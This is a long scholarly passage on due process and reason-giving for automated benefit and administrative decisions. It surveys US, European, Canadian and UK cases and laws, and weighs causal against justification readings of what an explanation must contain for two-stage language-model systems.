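A US state that stops someone's benefits has to give reasons, although an employer can usually reject an applicant without explanation. The Fourteenth Amendment's Due Process Clause forbids states to take people's property without a fair procedure, and in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the Supreme Court applied this to welfare payments. A recipient must get notice "detailing the reasons" and a hearing before her payments stop. To decide what else an agency owes her, courts weigh what she stands to lose, how likely the procedure is to produce mistakes that better safeguards would prevent, and what those safeguards would cost the government.

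Courts can examine an agency's calculation as well as the wording of its notice. An agency can lose in court because its calculation gives too many people the wrong amount, even if anyone can follow the arithmetic. By contrast, a lender can satisfy the notice rules in US credit law by giving accurate reasons for its model's decisions, even if the model predicts badly.

### Idaho's disability budgets

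Idaho pays for care that lets adults with developmental disabilities live at home instead of in institutions. Each of more than 3,000 participants gets an annual budget, which caps the services she can choose. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes how the state set it. An assessor visited the participant, interviewed a relative or guardian, and ticked boxes on a six-page inventory, such as whether she needed "supervision" or "assistance" with using the toilet. The assessor then entered the answers into a program that calculated

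budget = c + a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ

where c is a starting amount and each a is a sum, positive or negative, for one answer. For one participant, K.C., the program started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and continued through the other answers. This was a transparent executor, with a human assessor as the translator.

In July 2011 the state lowered the program's starting amount from $54,965.65 to $24,476.75, added living situation as a factor, changed the weights of other factors and stopped counting help with mobility. Many budgets fell that autumn, and the notices gave only the new amount. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a page by the participants' lawyers, the state refused to disclose its formula and called the reasons for the cuts trade secrets.

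A group of participants sued in January 2012, and the case reached the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), Judges Smith and Clifton wrote separate opinions but agreed that the notices were inadequate. An agency must give its reasons "in sufficient detail that the affected party can prepare a responsive defense". The court upheld an order that restored the old budgets until the state had a proper notice.

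The state had already proposed a better notice in 2012, with a general explanation of how the program worked and a copy of the participant's own calculation and inventory. The district court rejected it because it did not explain why the budget had changed. The ruling is awkward for two-stage systems because the formal record and the calculation are what they can disclose most easily. A participant who reads that she needs "supervision" with dressing cannot tell from this year's sheet that last year's listed "assistance", or that the state has cut everyone's starting amount.

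An executor can supply the missing comparison if the agency keeps the old program and the old record. With g₁ and z₁ for last year's program and record, and g₂ and z₂ for this year's,

change in budget = [g₂(z₁) − g₁(z₁)] + [g₂(z₂) − g₂(z₁)]

The first bracket is the effect of applying the new rules to last year's answers, and the second is the effect of the new answers. A participant would contest the first by challenging the state's rules and the second by challenging the assessor's findings.

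### Reasons for the facts

By 2016 the parties were disputing whether the budgets were right and how anyone could prove them wrong. The state had built the program from 733 of an original 3,512 records, after discarding many with obvious errors, such as a budget of $24 million. Its own staff estimated that the program gave too little to 10% or 15% of participants, but the state had never checked. Employees used to review budgets on request, and they raised 62% of those they reviewed. The court held that the program was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their property.

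The assessors had also scored each participant's abilities in a 20-page booklet and copied the scores by hand onto worksheets. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at the booklet but not use it at an appeal hearing, because the publisher held the copyright and wanted to keep the questions confidential. The court pointed out that nobody could prove an error in a booklet that the state could keep out of the hearing. It suggested that hearing officers could protect the publisher by restricting who saw the pages.

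The court then rejected the state's third attempt at a notice, on a narrow point that matters a great deal for translators. The form let an assessor tick a box saying that she had "observed or verified" a change in the participant's needs. The judge thought this was enough if she had watched the participant dress himself and seen that he had improved. If she had relied on a relative's comments or a document, she had to identify the source, because otherwise he would not know why she had changed the score.

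So the reasons had to cover the entries in the record as well as the sum. If a language model read a care report and changed "assistance" to "supervision", a notice that met this standard would presumably have to name the report. The notice would not have to include the report, since both sides agreed that it could leave out the evidence.

The court gave the state 90 days to produce four plans: to let participants use the booklet in appeals, to find a suitable representative for each participant, to define the "health and safety" test for raising a budget, and to improve the program and test it regularly. A partial settlement also gave the public the right to inspect and copy the state's budget methods. The case was still running seven years later, when the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2023) dealt with a dispute over the manual for a newer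 assessment.

### Arkansas's care hours

Arkansas began using an algorithm in January 2016 to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would receive. Seven of them sued a year later, alleging that the switch from nurses' assessments had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. A judge temporarily stopped the agency from reducing their hours, and the state's Supreme Court upheld that order.

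In May 2018 the trial judge ruled against the agency because of how it had announced the new rule, not because it had given individuals poor reasons. The Arkansas Department of Human Services acknowledges on its website that the judge found its public notice had not described the specific nature and significance of the change in method. People who might have objected before the state adopted the algorithm had too little warning of what it would do. The judge barred the agency from using the algorithm to set anyone's hours until it adopted the rule properly.

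The victory was short because the agency proposed an emergency rule and a legislative committee approved it the same week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). It could not simply go back to nurses, because the federal Medicaid office had told the agency that it "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", the newspaper reported. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court overturned a contempt order in the dispute. The chief justice dissented, writing that the agency appeared to have circumvented the ruling by "running to the legislature", according to the newspaper.

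Ledgerwood is therefore weak authority for a right to an explanation, but it does show that an agency may have to explain a new method to the public before using it. That would be a natural time to disclose that a language model will read people's files.

### Houston's teacher scores

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court in Texas considered a score that the district used in deciding which teachers to dismiss. A private company, SAS, calculated the score by comparing the improvement in test results of a teacher's students with a statistical expectation. Teachers received their scores and general information about the method, but SAS kept its software secret. The district conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own scores with the information they had.

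The court held that the teachers' due process claim could go to trial, because they had no meaningful way to check whether the district was about to dismiss them by mistake. It threw out their other constitutional claims. It also declined to make SAS reveal its trade secrets, reasoning that if a public body's use of a secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy. The district later settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify.

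The Texas court went further than the EU's Court of Justice, which did not give CK a general right to verify a credit bureau's explanation. But the Texas court never held a trial on the claim, and its ruling does not bind other courts.

### Tennessee's eligibility system

The most instructive case for two-stage systems comes from TennCare, Tennessee's Medicaid program, and involved no machine learning. TennCare covers about 1.7 million people. In 2019 it launched TEDS, a system built by the consulting firm Deloitte that applies written rules to each person's data and can decide a case overnight without human intervention. TEDS also writes the notices. When it finds that a condition is true, it adds the matching sentence to a template, which is in principle how a faithful notice should work.

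After a five-day trial, the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee ruled in August 2024 that TennCare had violated the Constitution, the Medicaid Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act. The court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) describes the case of Michael Hill, whose only income was a Social Security disability benefit. He qualified through a category for adults who became disabled before the age of 22, and its rules ignore that income. When TennCare moved his data into TEDS, the system put him in a different category, whose rules ignore less of that income. TEDS then determined that his income was over the limit.

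TEDS was right on the record it had, but that record put Hill in the wrong category, and his income was over the limit for it. His May 2019 notice stated that his income was too high for "the kind of TennCare Medicaid" he could get, but didn't name the category. His sister, who handled his affairs, knew his income hadn't changed and couldn't work out what had. The notice could easily have passed a consistency check like the one Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla ran on CalFresh cases, because the reason matched the rules and the recorded category. TennCare did not put Hill in the right category until April 2020.

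Other people lost coverage through faults at different points:

| Where the fault lay | What happened |
|---|---|
| Matching old records | TennCare merged DiJuana Davis's family with another that had the same case number, and sent her mail to the wrong address. It ended the family's coverage when she didn't reply, and she could not have an operation it had already approved. |
| Loading data | For months TEDS did not reliably load the signs that a person received, or had once received, a federal disability benefit. It did not properly load the markers for two categories until April 2023. |
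| Forms | A questionnaire didn't ask Carlissa Caudill whether she received that benefit, which entitled her to coverage. She went two months without coverage and avoided treatment for severe lung disease. |
| Staff | An employee looked for Patrick Guyton's category marker in the "normal place", did not find it and looked no further. |
| Website | An online form put a dollar sign before the number of hours that Joshua Riley worked each week, so 14 hours looked like $14. He did not lose coverage. |

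TennCare and Deloitte also had to repair several eligibility rules, so the executor had faults. But most of the individual cases in the opinion went wrong earlier, while software or staff were assembling the facts. Bad data and bad programming are hard to separate as causes, because when a program fails to load a marker, the programming fault produces a false record.

TennCare relied on this distinction when it argued that TEDS was designed to test everyone against every category, and that wrong decisions came from inaccurate data, employees' errors or other defects. The court held that the mistakes of the software and the staff were "ultimately TennCare's errors and mistakes". An agency that used a language model as its translator could expect the same answer if it argued that its executor had applied the law perfectly to what the model wrote.

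### What was wrong with the notices

Every notice ending someone's coverage stated that TennCare had looked at the facts it had and reviewed the person for its coverage groups. The court found this untrue because TEDS had missed information that TennCare had and could not reliably assess people for some groups. The reason given to Hill, too much income, accurately described the calculation, but the standard sentence about the review was false. A two-stage system could make the same mistake if its template said "we considered the documents you sent" and the translator had skipped a page.

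Until December 2022 the notices also cited no particular rule, only a 95-page set of regulations. More than 179,000 people received such a notice. A TennCare official admitted that federal law required a more specific citation, but TennCare had prioritized other system changes for over three years. TennCare argued in court that the plain-English explanation made up for the vague citation. The court disagreed, because a notice must state the action, the reason, the specific legal provision and the right to appeal, and doing one of these well does not excuse leaving out another. An executor has an advantage here because its programmers can attach the provision to each rule and have the program print it whenever that rule decides a case.

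The court did not require TennCare to explain why a person failed to qualify under each of more than 40 categories. The plaintiffs had hardly argued for this, so the question remains open. An executor could produce all of these explanations with no extra effort, though few people would read them.

Poor notices also made it harder to appeal. TennCare refused hearings to people who, in its view, had not raised a "valid factual dispute". It closed Caudill's first appeal because she had not said what mistake it had made, even though her notice had not given the facts behind the decision. The court held that this policy unlawfully denied people hearings.

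Between March 2019 and October 2022, TennCare received 88,604 timely appeals about coverage it had ended or reviewed, and it resolved 74,629 of them (84%) in the person's favor without a hearing. This is not the system's error rate, because some people probably won by sending in a missing document, and most of those who lost coverage may never have appealed. Still, the figure reflects poorly on notices that told people TennCare had already reviewed their facts.

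The ruling decided only whether TennCare had broken the law. A few weeks later, the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee's *Agreed Order Granting Motion to Alter or Amend the Judgment* (2024) clarified that the opinion was neither final nor open to appeal. According to the Tennessee Justice Center, which represents the plaintiffs, the court sent the parties to mediation over what TennCare must change and planned a hearing if mediation failed.

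### Knowable rules in Italy and France

European courts have focused more on the rule the software applies. In 2015 Italy's education ministry used an algorithm to assign newly hired teachers to posts across the country. Teachers complained that it had ignored their preferences and sent them far from home, while some lower-ranked colleagues got posts nearby. The ministry had not explained the assignments.

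The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled for the teachers in April 2019 (judgment 2270). It accepted automation, which it thought could make administration faster and more impartial. But it treated the algorithm as an administrative rule written by people in mathematical form, so the ordinary requirements for such rules applied. People must be able to learn who wrote it, how they developed it, how it reaches decisions, what priorities it sets and which data it uses. The agency must also translate the formula into the legal rule behind it, and a court must be able to review the whole process.

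In December 2019 (judgment 8472) the Council added that a human must be able to check, confirm or reject an automated decision. It also held that a software supplier to the state cannot use trade secrets to stop people from understanding the rule. A published executor could meet most of these demands. They are harder to meet with a translator, because nobody can state the rule by which a language model decides that a bank transfer is income.

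In decision 2018-765 DC of June 2018, France's Constitutional Council approved a law that allowed agencies to automate more individual decisions. It did so partly because an agency must be able to explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it applied the processing to her. To do that, the agency must control the processing and any changes to it. It therefore may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval. It also may not rely solely on an algorithm if it can't disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret.

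The Council did not ban machine learning. A model that an agency trains once and then freezes does not revise its own rules, and neither do most language models between updates. But a frozen model can still be too opaque for the agency to explain in detail, and an agency that rents one may not control the updates. Simpson and colleagues tested a commercial model whose answers changed without a new version number. A French agency that used such a model as its translator would struggle to argue that it controlled the processing.

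### Opaque criteria at the EU's borders

The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19) in June 2022. An EU directive requires airlines to pass passenger data to the authorities, which compare it with "pre-determined" criteria to identify people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. A Belgian human rights group challenged the Belgian law that implemented the directive.

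The Court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. On its reading, criteria are not "pre-determined" if a self-learning system can change them, or their weights, without human intervention or review. The Court was also concerned that if nobody can tell why a program flagged a passenger, she may be unable to challenge the result effectively in court.

The passenger need not see the criteria during the administrative procedure, because criminals could use them to avoid detection. But she must be able to understand how the criteria and the program work well enough to decide whether to go to court. The judge must then be able to examine the criteria and how the program applied them, which is possible only if both are intelligible to the judge. This resembles the arrangement for trade secrets in CK's case, where an authority or court can see information that the applicant cannot.

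### Finland's rules written by people

In May 2023 Finland put a similar idea into general legislation. Its amended Administrative Procedure Act lets an authority automate a decision only if the case needs no individual judgment, or if an official has already exercised that judgment. The program must follow processing rules that people wrote in advance based on the law. Anyone who does not get what they asked for must be able to have the decision reconsidered for free, and the authority may not automate that review. A related law requires authorities to document the rules, check their quality and formally approve a system before using it.

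The act rules out a model that learns from past cases whom to refuse, but an executor fits its requirements very well. Difficulties start when a language model supplies the facts.

In the case of the woman whose brother lent her €500, people wrote the rule that refuses anyone with an income above €2,000. But the translator classified the loan as income based on patterns in the model's training data, not a rule that someone wrote. An agency could argue that the translator only reads documents and that the decision itself follows the written rules. That argument is persuasive when the software copies a date from a certificate, but much less so when the classification decides the case, because the model is then doing what the act reserves for written rules or for an official.

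The safest design under the act would have an official confirm any classification that calls for judgment before the executor applies the rules. The authority could also write narrower rules, for example that a transfer counts as a loan if there is a signed agreement, and send the remaining cases to an official. The authority would still need to check how accurately the model recognized signed agreements.

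When a language model helps to draft the rules in advance, officials can fairly claim them as their own if they review the draft carefully before adopting it. But if they approve thousands of lines that they haven't understood, people have drawn up the rules only in a formal sense.

### Canada and the United Kingdom

Canada regulates automated decisions by federal agencies through the Treasury Board's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in force since 2019. The directive covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them, so a system is still covered if an official approves the final decision. Agencies must rate each system's likely impact from I to IV, and a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

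When a system above the lowest level leads an agency to refuse a benefit or service, the agency must explain in plain language what part the system played. It must describe the data, the criteria and operations applied to them, and the system's output. It must also justify the decision and give the main factors behind it. In the invented case, an agency that followed the directive would have to disclose that software had read the woman's bank statement. If it described the operations properly, it would also disclose that the software had counted the €500 as income, and she could then challenge that.

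British law is less specific. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the UK's version of Article 22 of the GDPR. When an organization makes a significant decision with no meaningful human involvement, it must give the person information about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. The act doesn't list what the information must contain, so a short statement that her income was too high might be enough. Courts can separately require a public body to give fuller reasons when these are needed for fairness.

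| | Canada's directive | UK act of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Does it cover software that only assists an official? | Yes | No, if the official is meaningfully involved |
| Must the agency describe how the system processed the person's data? | Yes, for most refusals | Not expressly |
| Does it bind private companies? | No | Yes |

### Agencies accused of using language models

Cases about public bodies and language models have so far involved invented legal authorities more often than misread facts. In October 2025, in *KMG Wires v. National Faceless Assessment Centre*, the Bombay High Court set aside a tax assessment that relied on nonexistent judgments. It warned officials to verify AI output before using it in a decision.

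A year later the same court dealt with a customs order against Quanta Logistics. Contestability's *A reason anyone can check is easy to contest* (2026), an article by Kerry Thornhill, describes the case. The company argued that the customs commissioner had used AI instead of thinking independently, and that two Supreme Court judgments cited in the order appeared in no law report or database. It had asked for copies but had not received them. On 30 October 2026 the court quashed the order with the customs authorities' consent and sent the case back, allowing eight weeks to finish the new proceedings.

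Because both sides agreed to this, the ruling establishes little about AI. The court did not record that it had checked the citations, and the authorities did not admit to using AI. The court also did not say what reasons an official must give after using a language model.

Thornhill points out that the company could find the problem without anything from inside the customs office, because Supreme Court judgments are public. An importer refused because of an unexplained risk score would have nothing to look up. Entries in a formal record fall between these two cases. The woman with the €500 loan knows better than the agency whether she has to pay her brother back, so she can catch the mistake as soon as she sees the entry, but if her notice gives only her total income, she first has to get the record.

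## Does the law want the true cause of a decision or a good legal ground for it?

Suppose a benefits clerk decides to refuse an applicant because she dislikes him. She then checks his file, finds that his income is over the limit and gives that as the reason in her letter. The letter is false if the law requires the cause of the decision, but acceptable if the law requires facts and rules that justify it, since his income made him ineligible whatever she thought of him.

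By contrast, the notice sent to the woman whose brother lent her €500 gives the true cause but does not justify the refusal, because the loan should not have counted as income.

Lawyers and engineers often use "reasons" to mean both the causes of a decision and the legal grounds for it. On a causal reading, an explanation must report what produced the decision, so it has to be faithful. On a justification reading, it must state a ground that the facts and the law support, even if that ground played no part in producing the decision.

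### The case for the true cause

The wording of credit and data protection law supports the view that an explanation must give the true cause of a decision. Regulation B requires the factors "actually considered or scored", and the EU's Court of Justice requires the procedure "actually applied". A lender that refused someone because of his occupation can't lawfully name his card balances instead, even if balances that high would have justified a refusal. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026), which sorts uses of AI by the explanations they require, likewise concludes that when the purpose is compliance with laws such as the GDPR, people demand "the true reason".

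Discrimination is probably the best argument for this reading. Most loan applicants have some weakness in their files, so a lender that discriminated could usually cite a legitimate ground for refusal. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) warns that an unfaithful explanation can give the impression of principled reasoning while concealing biased or arbitrary patterns.

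In US employment law, an employer cannot defeat a discrimination claim with a good ground for dismissal that it discovered only afterwards. The *Nashville Banner*, a newspaper, dismissed Christine McKennon, who was 62, and she sued for age discrimination. During the case she admitted that she had copied confidential documents, and the paper said it would have dismissed her at once for that. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), the Supreme Court held that her claim survived because the paper could not have dismissed her for something it didn't know, though the misconduct could reduce what she recovered.

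Even where the law requires an explanation to give causes, it doesn't require all of them. A US lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. The word "actually" covers only the factors the lender weighed, so a loan officer who refuses someone for a short credit history must name the short history, but not whatever experience made her wary of such applicants.

### The case for a good ground

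In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) argues that the law calls for a justification of credit scoring decisions. Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how people arrive at a conclusion and how they defend it. A judge may arrive at a decision partly through intuition or bias, but the parties receive an argument from facts and legal sources, and nobody expects a record of which neurons fired. Górski thinks that methods such as SHAP often give consumers the equivalent of that record rather than an argument for the decision.

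In earlier research, Górski and a colleague showed lawyers texts in which software had marked the passages most relevant to its classification. The lawyers were unsure what to make of the markings because they were used to working with facts, evidence and chains of argument. A refused borrower who receives a list of weights is likely to understand even less. Górski calls the result a "regulatory fiction", in which the lender has formally complied but the borrower has learned nothing she can use.

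On this view, the lender owes her the facts of her case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument that connects them to the refusal. Górski compares a credit score to expert testimony. A Polish court may consult an expert, but it can't justify its judgment merely by reporting that the expert decided the matter. Likewise, a bank should not be able to justify a refusal merely by citing a score. The EU's consumer credit directive partly supports this, because it lets the borrower give her point of view, which is hard to do without an argument to respond to.

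Other work suggests that technical explanations fit legal purposes badly. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), legal scholars assessed several explanation methods under the GDPR through a questionnaire and interviews. The scholars found the explanations hard to understand, criticized their content and doubted that such explanations would help people exercise their rights. Their views were too mixed to establish that any one method complied. According to *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026), a systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber found that most of the academic literature meant to connect the law with explainable AI fails to do so.

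Laws differ in how much faithfulness they require. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) uses a legal expert's grouping of the AI Act's demands for explanation and records whether faithfulness is mandatory, desirable or unspecified for each. This classification allows the required level of faithfulness to vary even within a single statute.

Górski's argument is weaker for loans than for benefits. A benefit statute lists conditions, and an agency that refuses someone has to show that she failed one of them. Nobody has a general right to a loan, so a lender's refusal often doesn't have to satisfy any legal rule. The consumer credit directive does require lenders to assess borrowers on relevant and accurate information about their finances, so a lender that refused someone because of her friends on social media would lack a good ground. But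 if a lender sets a high minimum income, a borrower who falls below it has little to dispute except the figure.

The comparison with judges is also of limited help. Courts accept a judge's stated reasons partly because they cannot rerun the judge's decision with one fact changed. An examiner can do that with a model, easily and many times, so a lender has less excuse for not knowing what caused its decision.

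Górski ends by suggesting that a language model could write the justifications. It would receive the case data and the output of technical explanation methods, and a layer of logical rules would help keep it from inventing things. A two-stage system has much the same components, but its rules compute the decision, whereas the rules in Górski's proposal help justify a decision the scoring model has already made. That justification could be legally sound and still have nothing to do with why the lender refused.

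### The ground an agency relied on

US administrative law falls between the two readings. In the late 1930s, the managers of a utility company, Federal Water Service, bought its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was supervising its reorganization. The SEC let other holders exchange their preferred shares for stock in the new company, but required the managers to give up the shares they had bought for the purchase price plus interest. The SEC's reason was that courts had long forbidden people in a position of trust to trade this way.

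In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court found that the courts had not established the rule on which the SEC had based its order. The government's lawyers also defended the order with the SEC's own experience of reorganizations, but the Court would not consider that ground because the SEC had not relied on it when issuing the order. The SEC then issued the same order again, this time relying on its experience, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

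*Chenery* is hard to reconcile with the view that the law requires only a good legal ground for a decision. A good ground for the order existed in 1943, but the Court rejected the order because the SEC had acted on a bad one. However, the Court compared the lawyers' argument with the reasons given in the SEC's own decision, and did not ask what had actually motivated the commissioners.

Two years before *Chenery*, the Court had discouraged questioning officials about how they reached their decisions. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), livestock traders had questioned the Secretary of Agriculture in court about how he set their maximum fees, including how much of the evidence he had read. The Court said he should never have been questioned in this way, just as a judge may not be. It later allowed an exception where there is strong evidence of bad faith.

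That exception mattered in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The Secretary of Commerce wanted to ask about citizenship in the census and said that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting rights. Documents showed that he had wanted the question long before the Justice Department requested it, and that his own staff had prompted the request. The Court accepted that an agency could lawfully ask the question, but it sent the decision back because the stated reason was "contrived". It also said that an official may have unstated reasons alongside a genuine one.

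So a federal agency must give a legally adequate ground when it decides, and must actually have relied on that ground, but it does not have to give a full account of what caused the decision. If the clerk who disliked the applicant worked for such an agency, a court would probably accept her letter unless the applicant had strong evidence that his income was a pretext.

EU law has a similar rule about timing. In *Michel v Parliament* (1981), the Court of Justice held that an institution can't repair a failure to give reasons by supplying them once the person has gone to court. *Reasoned A(I)dministration* describes the purpose of the EU duty as enabling people to challenge decisions and courts to review them. Both purposes require a ground that someone can test, which would be hard to do if the institution could replace it at will.

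### How much must an agency disclose?

Coglianese and Lehr (2019), in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, argue that US law requires only modest transparency about algorithms. They distinguish "fishbowl transparency", which lets the public see what the government is doing, from "reasoned transparency", which requires the government to explain why. Neither has ever required total openness, and they think an agency that uses machine learning responsibly can satisfy the duty to give reasons by explaining the algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning.

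Much of their argument is that if the law doesn't require a complete account of how an official's judgment works, it would be odd to require one for a model, particularly a more accurate one. They also point out that most public uses of machine learning at the time left the final decision to people. For example, cities used it to choose which restaurants to inspect, and the tax authorities used it to choose which returns to audit.

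A general description may well be enough for a restaurant that gets an inspection, but it was not enough in Idaho, where the court wanted disabled people to learn why their budgets had changed. Coglianese and Lehr are therefore more convincing about how an agency can defend its choice of tool than about what it owes a person who loses a benefit.

Engstrom and Ho, in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, are less confident in existing law. They examined how the Social Security Administration uses AI in disability cases and how the SEC uses it to choose enforcement targets. They found shortcomings in the usual forms of legal review, both before an agency adopts a tool and after the agency has acted.

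### Checking the ground without looking at the cause

The food aid study by Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla relies almost entirely on the justification reading. They argue that a notice must satisfy the law whether a model, a fixed program or a caseworker made the decision, and their solver does not analyze how the agency decided.

One of their cases concerned a man in San Diego County who worked at Target and also received unemployment benefits. In 2020 the county moved to end his food aid because his gross income was too high for a household of one. OpenAI's o1 had translated the regulation into a rule:

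income > limit for household size → not eligible

The hearing record showed wages of $728.11 and unemployment benefits of $1,950.30, for a total of $2,678.41. The solver compared this total with a limit of $2,082 and found the county's reason consistent with the rule. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla then changed only the outcome, to "eligible". The solver reported a conflict and identified the right regulation.

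They repeated this for 50 cases, ten in each of five categories, which made 100 tests. Based on the category figures, the solver's answers matched the expected ones in 98% of tests, although the paper gives 97.7% overall. The solver was less precise in naming the provision that caused a conflict.

| Category | Correct answers | F1 for naming the provision |
|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | 100% | 0.83 |
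| Residency | 100% | 0.79 |
| Resources | 100% | 0.72 |
| Student status | 90% | 0.64 |
| Income | 100% | 0.51 |

F1 combines precision, the share of the named provisions that were right, with recall, the share of the right provisions that the solver named:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Each test had one right provision. If the solver listed it along with two wrong ones, precision would be 1/3, recall 1 and F1 0.5. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla report that the solver consistently included the right provision, so the low score for income probably means that it often listed a couple of others too, and a lawyer could still use a list that short.

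The accuracy figures are harder to interpret because every faulty notice in the tests was artificial. An agency is unlikely to approve someone while stating that his income is too high. It is much more likely to apply last year's limit or overlook an exemption, and the tests did not measure how often the solver would detect these errors.

A pass also proves less than it seems to, because the solver only checks whether the reason, the facts, the outcome and the rules can all be true together. The income rule makes some people ineligible, but it doesn't make everyone else eligible. Taken alone, it is consistent with refusing a man who earns $1,000, since he might be ineligible for some other reason. To catch that refusal, the solver would also need rules for when the agency must approve someone. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla acknowledge that their rules don't cover all of the law and leave out standards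 that call for judgment.

A pass doesn't confirm the facts either, and it isn't evidence of what caused the decision. If a caseworker had ended the San Diego man's aid out of dislike and looked up his income afterwards, the solver would have returned the same result.

### Which reading favors two-stage systems?

A strict causal reading of the law is hard to satisfy with a two-stage system. A full account of why the program refused the woman's loan would have to include why the language model recorded the €500 as income, which nobody can fully explain.

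The justification reading is easier to satisfy. Under it, the model's inner workings are as irrelevant as a clerk's train of thought, and the remaining question is whether the €500 was income, which the woman, her brother and the agency can all argue about. The executor supplies a rule and the steps from the recorded facts to the result, which is close to the form of a legal argument. *Executable explanation traces for legal LLM predictions via retrieval-augmented codification* similarly argues that a legal explanation should help people see which conditions were applied and whether legal sources support them.

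But a pure justification reading would also accept a much worse system. An agency could let an opaque model decide and then have a program search the regulations for a rule that supported each result. Its notices could pass the solver's check. A system that was faithful by construction would have no advantage over this one, because nobody would check whether the stated ground was the real one.

*Chenery* adds the missing requirement that the stated ground be the one the agency relied on, as well as legally good. This combined standard suits two-stage systems best, because the executor can't decide on one ground and report another. *An Uninterpretable Right* argues that legal explanations presuppose both an intelligible cause and a normative justification, and that most modern machine learning can provide neither. An executor provides the cause from the formal record onward, and it also provides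 the justification if the record and the rules are correct.

Courts accept decisions by people whose thoughts they can't inspect, but the translator must still support what it writes. Nobody examined the Idaho assessors' thoughts, but when they relied on a relative or a document to change a score, they had to identify the source. A language model can also cite a passage for each entry. The passage may not be what led the model to the entry, but on the justification reading this is acceptable if the passage supports the entry. In the woman's case, the bank statement shows only that her brother sent her €500, not that the money was income.

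## Can a true explanation still fail the person who receives it?

Suppose the translator makes no mistakes. The formal record matches the documents, the rules match the law, and the executor's stated reasons are exactly why it refused the application. The applicant still needs a letter she can read, and acting on the true reason it gives may not help her.

### From the trace to the letter

An executor can save a trace, which lists the facts and rules it used and the result of each step. *XAI-LAW* (2026) describes a tool that models court decisions as logic programs and prints such a trace as a tree. In one example, the top line states the conclusion that Carlo is guilty of injuring Beatrice, and each indented line gives the ground for the line above it. A benefits trace could have the same form. Its top line might state that the applicant is not eligible because their income of 2,300 exceeds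 2,000, and the next line that their income is 2,300 because they earn 1,900 in wages and a lodger pays them 400. The trace might continue for dozens of lines. Few applicants would find the line that matters to them, and under the ruling in CK's case, a company can't comply merely by describing every step.

The operator therefore has to shorten and reword the trace. As with the formal record, a fixed template keeps the letter faithful, but a language model's paraphrase may not. *Moxia* (2026) describes a strict safeguard in a system for mathematical problems. The component that writes the explanation receives only the recorded steps, not the problem, so it can't add steps. If the system has no derivation to show, the user gets a message that the explanation is unavailable.

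Templates may make explanations only slightly harder to read, despite their reputation for clumsy prose. In *Template-based Explainable Inference over High-Stakes Financial Knowledge Graphs*, Colombo, Baldazzi and colleagues (2024) worked with financial rules that Italy's central bank had written in a Datalog-like language. Their software analyzes the rules in advance to find the limited number of patterns in which they combine, then generates text from those patterns instead of from isolated rules. They report explanations comparable in quality to a language model's. They also guarantee that their explanations are correct and complete, whereas a language model may omit a critical step.

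Other tests favor templates less clearly. In *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (2025), a rule-based program for turning data into sentences made fewer unsupported statements than neural models, which wrote more fluently. But in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems* (2025), a similar program made more major unsupported statements than a prompted language model, probably in part because some of its rules, which a language model had helped to produce, contained errors. A typical rule was only five lines long, so a person could find and correct the errors. An error in a template repeats in every letter, as TennCare's false sentence about reviewing people's facts did, but one correction fixes every later letter.

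Alviano, Capalbo and Piccolo (2026) limit the language model's role by first turning each item of a solver's output into a fragment of text, which a template can do, and then using the model mainly to join the fragments. This leaves less room for invented content, though the model can still drop a fragment. In *Rule2Text* (2025), human evaluators gave language models' explanations of logical rules encouraging ratings for accuracy and clarity, but complex rules remained difficult.

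A language model might also write different letters to people with the same record. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked five models to justify identical decisions about people who differed only in a demographic detail, usually signaled by a name. Paired explanations differed in length by 30 words on average. The average doesn't account for which person got the longer text, so it includes harmless variation in wording and doesn't show that any group fared worse. Still, an agency could more easily defend a template that gives both people the same letter.

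In *The explanation dialogues*, several legal experts also asked for a written explanation in place of charts, or alongside them. Nine experts completed the study's questionnaire on loan refusals, in the role of a bank's in-house adviser, and the researchers held six interviews. Some experts saw rules of the form "if these facts hold, refuse", each with a second rule for the opposite result. These rules are close to what an executor produces, yet opinions of them ranged from "hardly helpful" to clearer than the other explanations, and one expert thought them too difficult for an ordinary bank customer. The experts wanted to know what would happen if the applicant changed something other than the fact in the rule.

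Only four of the questionnaires covered these rules, and the rules approximated an opaque model rather than making the decision themselves. Those four are therefore weak evidence about executors, but they suggest that people won't necessarily understand an explanation just because it is a rule. One interviewee also complained that most of the explanations lacked the kind of argument a person would want to use to contest a decision.

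### When one true reason is not enough

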